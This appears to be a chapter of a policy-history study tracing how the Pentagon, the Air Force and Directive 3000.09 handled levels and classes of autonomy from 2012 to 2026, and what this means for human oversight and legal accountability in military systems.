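Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey with two co-authors from the US Army Research Laboratory, still rate ten types of human-machine system as low, medium or high in autonomy. They define autonomy as a higher level of automation that operates without human intervention, which is the reading the Board had tried to replace in 2012. But they rate teams of people and autonomous agents as high in both autonomy and human involvement, so their ratings don't fit a single scale on which more of one means less of the other.

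People who write requirements seem to have less use for levels. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements for teams of people and robots from 14 sources, including aviation and space standards. They considered organising them by level of autonomy but decided that levels describe general ways of working together and do not correspond to specific types of requirement. Instead, they based their categories on a NASA standard, sorting requirements by matters such as what information a robot provides, who controls it and what happens when it fails. They could place 412 of 448 requirements from other sources in these categories. Levels still appear in their example of a requirement about control, in which a person sets the robot's level of automation.

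## How far defence institutions changed, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon followed only some of the Defense Science Board's 2012 advice. Officials repeated the new framework in briefings and accepted that they should choose the degree of automation separately for each function, but they kept writing about levels. In November 2012, four months after the Board forwarded its report, the Pentagon also adopted classes of weapon that amount to a short scale of human control.

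### Where the echelon framework appeared

The clearest sign of adoption comes from the Autonomy Community of Interest, a Pentagon group that coordinated research on autonomy across the armed services. Its head presented the group's plans to industry in March 2015. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) gave the Board's definition of autonomy, listed all three parts of the Board's framework, and stated that neither a soldier nor a machine is truly autonomous. Its summary of the Board's report left out the advice to abandon levels.

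He described the echelon view as "scope of control". That phrase leaves out the Board's main question, which was who performs each function. It could refer merely to how many vehicles one person directs.

The framework also had little visible effect on how the group organised its work. Bornstein counted $149 million for autonomy research in the president's budget for fiscal 2015. The group divided the field into four areas: machine perception and reasoning, interaction between people and machines, teams of machines, and testing. These are fields of technology, so a program to help a mission commander and one to help a vehicle operator could fall in the same area. Officials could not tell from the totals whether the higher echelons were still getting less attention, one of the Board's main concerns.

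Some of the Board's ideas survived within the four areas. Bornstein wanted people and machines to be able to adjust "the level of authority and decision-making" as the mission and their relative performance changed, which is essentially the Board's timeline view expressed in terms of levels. One hard problem he listed for teams of machines was how a single unit's intelligence should relate to that of its team and coalition, which is close to a question about echelons. For testing, however, the long-term aim was to demonstrate evidence for "a fully autonomous system", although he had said twenty slides earlier that there was no such thing.

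An Army research project came closer to the Board's thinking. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014) describes an experiment that the Army's robotics alliance planned for fiscal 2014. In the scenario, four or five soldiers moving through a town hear that a fugitive has entered a building ahead. The commander cannot safely split the unit, so he tells a robot to cover the back door. The robot has to interpret the order, match it to the building in view, move safely to a good vantage point, watch the door, report anything important and return to the unit.

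The alliance sorted the robot's tasks into thinking, looking, moving, talking and physical work, and listed the obstacles to each. One obstacle was that robots could not explain what they were doing, mainly because they had no representation of it. A designer learns more from this list than from a level of automation, but the list covers only the robot. The Board would also have asked what the commander does during those minutes. For instance, somebody has to decide whether the robot should follow a man who leaves by the back door or stay in case he is not the fugitive.

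Bornstein described this alliance too, along with projects on trust and on teams of naval vehicles, and explained the aims of all three without using the echelons. The air-battle concept of Voshell and colleagues, with its battle managers and pilots, remains a better example of design by layer of command, although it was a concept rather than a fielded system. On this evidence, the echelon view influenced how officials introduced the subject more than how they organised research.

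### Levels without numbers

In its 2014 roadmap, the Department of Defense said the relevant question was "Which activities or functions are appropriate for what level of automation?" The department had accepted half of the Board's argument. It would consider each function separately but still give each one a level of automation.

The department used landing as an example. It said that most of its unmanned aircraft landed themselves, more accurately and with fewer accidents and less training than manual landing. An operator watched and could cancel the landing or order another approach. Eighteen months earlier, the Board had complained that the services neglected automatic landing. Both statements may be true, because the department's count presumably includes thousands of small drones, while the Board was thinking largely of the Predator.

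The department's longer-term plans again described progress as a rise through levels of automation. From 2017 to 2022, it expected research to move capabilities "further along the scale from automatic to autonomous behavior". After that, it expected higher levels of automation, including fully autonomous ground vehicles for the Marine Corps. It expected to save staff as the level rose, but conceded that nobody had identified specific ways to reach these higher levels. The Board would probably have replied that nobody could, because "greater autonomy" does not specify which function an engineer should work on.

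The next roadmap, for 2017 to 2042, followed the same pattern. The Department of Defense described a "broad spectrum of autonomy" from remote control to nearly full autonomy. In the near term it wanted features such as collision avoidance. Later it expected trucks that follow a lead vehicle and robotic wingmen for piloted aircraft, and eventually people working in teams with nearly fully autonomous machines.

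Neither of these discussions uses the four numbered levels of the 2011 roadmap, which partly answers the Board's complaint that levels divide a continuum into artificial steps. But the department kept the more troublesome part of the old scales, the assumption that each step up is progress, to which the Board had also objected. Dropping the numbers also removed the more useful part, because testers could check a system against a numbered level, whereas any increase would satisfy a requirement for "greater levels of autonomy".

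### The Air Force's six levels

The Air Force kept explicit levels. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from its Office of the Chief Scientist, set out six in a vision of how airmen and software should work together. The chief scientist was Mica Endsley, who had tested intermediate levels with David Kaber in the 1990s. The table gives the levels with invented examples from the search for the missile launcher.

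| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | Nothing | The vehicle operator steers a camera by hand |
| Implementation aiding | Carries out a person's decisions | A drone flies to waypoints that the operator has entered |
| Situation awareness support | Combines data into a picture that suits the person's decisions | Software puts reports from all three drones on one map |
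| Decision aiding | Lists options and rates them | Software ranks several ways to divide the search area |
| Supervisory control | Performs the whole function, while a person sets goals and can step in | Software keeps redividing the area while the team leader watches |
| Full autonomy | Performs the whole function, and nobody can step in | A drone that has lost its link flies home |

Endsley's office applied the levels to separate functions and expected the levels to change during a mission, so two of the Board's main objections do not apply. The six levels do not form a single scale, because putting reports on a map and flying to waypoints are different jobs, and a drone system may do either, both or neither. They are common combinations of four functions: carrying out actions, monitoring, generating options and choosing between them. Endsley and Kaber had used nearly the same four in their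 experiment.

Its example of full autonomy is a system on the F-16, a fighter with a pilot aboard. The software continuously checks whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and calculates possible escape paths. At the last possible moment it takes control, pulls the aircraft away, levels the wings and hands control back. This system was already in service and fully autonomous for a few seconds and a single function, although the Board had written that fully autonomous systems do not exist. It also had nothing to do with removing the pilot. Applying full autonomy to a single function makes it much less alarming than a chart that ends in swarms.

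The document was advisory and opens with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent Air Force policy. Endsley was also defending an approach she had helped create. Even so, her office showed that designers could keep using levels of automation without treating them as targets for whole aircraft.

### Five answers about one drone

The Board had hoped to end the Department of Defense's arguments over definitions, but officials and advisers kept producing new definitions. The department's 2014 roadmap treated remote control and autonomy as alternatives, so an aircraft under remote control was not autonomous. In 2015 the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist called the two independent, because a remotely controlled aircraft can perform some functions by itself.

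The Defense Science Board changed its definition of autonomy in 2016. Its *Summer Study on Autonomy* kept the 2012 idea of delegation within limits, describing autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to "an authorized entity" that may act within specific boundaries. But it also distinguished autonomous systems from automated ones, which the 2012 task force had chosen not to do. Under the 2016 definition, a system that follows fixed rules with no deviation permitted is merely automated. An autonomous system must put together possible courses of action and choose between them, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. The Department of Defense adopted this definition almost word for word in its roadmap for 2017 to 2042.

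The example of a drone flying home after losing its link shows how this changed the vocabulary. The table classifies that behaviour, assuming the drone follows a fixed, stored response. Only the 2014 roadmap discusses this case directly, and the other classifications follow from the definitions.

| Source | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Board's task force, 2012 | Autonomy | Designers delegated the response and set its limits |
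| Department of Defense, 2014 | Automation | The drone carries out preprogrammed instructions |
| Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, 2015 | Automation by its definition, full autonomy by its levels | The actions are fixed in advance, but nobody can step in |
| Defense Science Board, 2016 | Automation | Fixed rules allow no deviation |
| Department of Defense, roadmap for 2017 to 2042 | Automation | Same distinction as in 2016 |

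In 2016 the Defense Science Board found that the vast majority of the Pentagon's unmanned systems were remotely operated rather than autonomous, and that progress had been slow. By the 2012 study's definition, any of those systems that could follow waypoints or fly home already had some autonomy. The services may well have been slow, but a reader who compares the two studies could mistake the 2016 study's stricter definition for a lack of progress.

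The 2016 study kept other parts of the earlier argument. Its members accepted that no person or machine is truly autonomous, so they sometimes preferred the term "autonomous capabilities". They also used David Woods's terms, listing observability and directability among what machines would probably offer soon. They thought machines might understand people's intentions only in the long term. But when introducing the subject, they sorted technologies by whether each helped a machine to sense, decide, act or work in a team. Engineers can use this grouping to plan research, but it does not prompt anyone to ask what is left for the team leader to do.

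### Three classes of weapon

The Pentagon needed rules for weapons as well as a vocabulary. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. As of March 2026, the latest version was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), distinguishes weapons by what a person does once the weapon is active. The final column of the table is a rough comparison with the ten-level scale and is not part of the directive.

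| Class | Meaning | Example | Nearest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | A homing missile that an operator fires at a chosen aircraft | Up to 5 |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can select and engage targets by itself, but an operator can step in and stop it | Patriot in automatic mode | 6 |
| Autonomous, without such supervision | Can select and engage targets by itself after activation | A weapon that searches an area and attacks what it finds, out of contact | 7 and above |

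The directive defines the operator-supervised class as part of the autonomous one. All the classes concern only the selection and engagement of targets. A semi-autonomous missile may steer itself for its whole flight, and software may find and rank possible targets, as long as an operator selects the targets. The directive is closer to the Board's thinking than it looks, because it grades one function rather than a whole vehicle.

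The classes also determine how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before the services field them. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain supervised defences against sudden or very large attacks do not need this approval. Program managers therefore have a strong practical reason to know which class a design belongs to.

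As Breaking Defense reported in 2023, the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. It mainly requires that a weapon's design leave the people in charge of it "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. These levels are not numbered, and "appropriate" might mean approving every shot from one weapon but only deciding where and when to switch on another.

Officials have not always applied the classes consistently. The Department of Defense said in its roadmap for 2017 to 2042 that it had no autonomous weapon able to search for, identify, track, select and engage targets independently of an operator's input. That is hard to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, unless turning the mode on counts as input. In July 2026 Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised"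 and "lethal autonomous" weapons. It argued for tightening the Pentagon's definitions rather than starting again.

### Why accountability favours categories

The law of war places duties on people, so a military lawyer needs to know what each person decided. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that the directive requires commanders and operators who authorise or direct the use of such weapons, or operate them, to take appropriate care and comply with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. In the search for the launcher, those roles might belong to the mission commander, the team leader and the vehicle operator. The directive therefore spreads responsibility across echelons, even though its classes describe only how an operator controls a weapon.

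Such care should prevent what the directive calls an "unintended engagement". According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version defined this as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive listed jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations among the causes of the failures that lead to unintended engagements. Patriot's destruction of the F-18 in 2003 would fit this definition, since the director who gave the order did not intend an attack.

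After such an event, where investigators begin depends on the weapon's class. With a semi-autonomous weapon, they can ask who selected the target and what that person knew. With an operator-supervised weapon, they have to ask whether anyone had enough time and information to stop it. If no one could have stopped it, they have to look at the people who activated it, authorised its use or approved its design.

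An echelon grid can describe the same event in more detail, but only if designers have filled it in precisely. The Board's phrase "a mix of humans and/or computers" is a realistic description of how people work, but it doesn't identify anyone an investigator could question. Lawyers also have to review a weapon before anyone has used it, when the eventual crew and mission may be unknown. They can apply a category at that stage because the category depends on the weapon's design.

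A category such as "operator-supervised" can still give false reassurance, because it establishes only that an operator is able to intervene. She may not understand the situation in time. A lawyer who treats the category as proof of effective supervision makes the same mistake that Hawley found among Patriot's developers and users.

### Autonomy in the command staff

In 2012 the Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to look beyond vehicles to the work of commanders. It returned to the point in 2016, distinguishing "autonomy in motion", meaning robots and vehicles, from "autonomy at rest", meaning software that plans or advises. One of its more ambitious proposals was software to plan air operations autonomously. Such software could not be placed on the 2002 chart of drones' progress towards level 10, because it is not an aircraft.

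By 2026 this kind of software had become central to the Pentagon's plans. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report from June, covers an announcement of new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described a network of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The network is supposed to give commanders better information faster, and people are supposed to make every targeting decision.

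In the search for the launcher, such a tool might compare a new target report with other intelligence, estimate how long the target will stay in place and list the aircraft that could reach it. The mission commander would then decide whether to divert a drone from the search. If the Pentagon keeps to Stanley's description, the network will heavily automate the analysis of information and leave the choice to a person.

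His statement describes an intention rather than a measured result. The closest public tests, the Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments, compared people's performance with software's. But a commander who uses the network will work with it, and her decisions may be better or worse than hers or the network's alone.

The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist summarised earlier research finding that people combine a computer's recommendation with what they already know, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. A bad recommendation therefore makes a mistake more likely, even when people think they are judging independently. Decisions can also take longer because people have to consider the recommendation as well.

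Software that criticises a person's plan has worked much better. The commander first decides what to do, and the computer then runs quick simulations of her plan to look for weaknesses. Its advice cannot bias her first judgement because it comes afterwards. None of the ten levels describes a computer that only tests a person's plan. From level 2 upwards, the computer contributes options or actions of its own. The Board's complaint about levels is justified here, since a designer who works through the scale could miss one of the better designs. The echelon view would not suggest this design either, although it would at least show which commander was making the plan.

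### Policy in 2026

According to NDTV, the Pentagon also approved new joint doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It also foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous ones. It warns that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

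The doctrine's key phrase is less precise than the 1978 scale. "Human monitoring" could mean that a person has time to stop the AI, as at level 6, or that she learns afterwards what it did, as at level 7. "Actions" is just as vague, because the AI could be initiating a search of old images or a far more consequential strike. A planner would need a level of automation to clarify "human monitoring" and a list of functions to clarify "actions".

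Policy on the weapons themselves was changing too. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year afterwards to keep up with AI. The update was due in early September, and in late July Just Security still described it as pending.

CSIS discusses treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The three classes do not handle this case well. Treating the kill chain this way would require a new definition of an autonomous weapon and changes to doctrine and training.

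Suppose software marks a shape as the missile launcher, puts it at the top of the commander's list and assigns an armed drone to attack it. The vehicle operator sees the proposal and approves it after a few seconds. The directive classes the drone as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. It would do so even if the software further up the chain were badly unreliable and the operator had no other information. The echelon view is most useful here because it shows that the operator's approval depends on software outputs from other layers of command.

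### Why levels survived

The later roadmaps give little support to the plausible explanation that levels survived because buyers need contract terms they can test. If this were the main reason, one would expect the roadmaps to contain numbered levels with clear criteria, but the department wrote of spectrums and "greater levels", which no tester can measure. Mavridou and colleagues also found levels of little help in classifying actual requirements. Program offices may still have written levels into individual contracts, because a roadmap is only a statement of direction.

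The need for legal accountability better explains the weapon classes. The Pentagon adopted them within months of the Board's advice and kept the basic approach when it revised the directive in 2023. In 2026 the president ordered an update to the directive, not its repeal. But accountability does not explain why anyone would assign a level to route planning or image analysis, and it requires far fewer than ten levels. For most purposes, a lawyer needs to know whether a person had to approve an attack, could have stopped it, or could do neither.

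The case for real usefulness is that people have repeatedly distinguished a computer that waits for approval from one that acts unless someone objects. Sheridan and Verplank made this distinction, Patriot's engineers built two modes around it, and the directive places two of its classes on either side of it. Some of these people probably borrowed from each other, but the distinction has still proved useful to engineers, soldiers and lawyers with quite different concerns. The finer steps have not been as successful. Endsley's six levels may help designers think of alternatives, but her office's use of them is weak evidence of their value because she had spent years developing such schemes.

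None of the three explanations explains why the roadmaps depict steady progress towards full autonomy. In many passages, "greater levels of autonomy" just means "more autonomy". The reason for wanting more had hardly changed since 2002. Bornstein listed personnel savings first among the drivers of the research, and the department promised them again in its 2014 roadmap.
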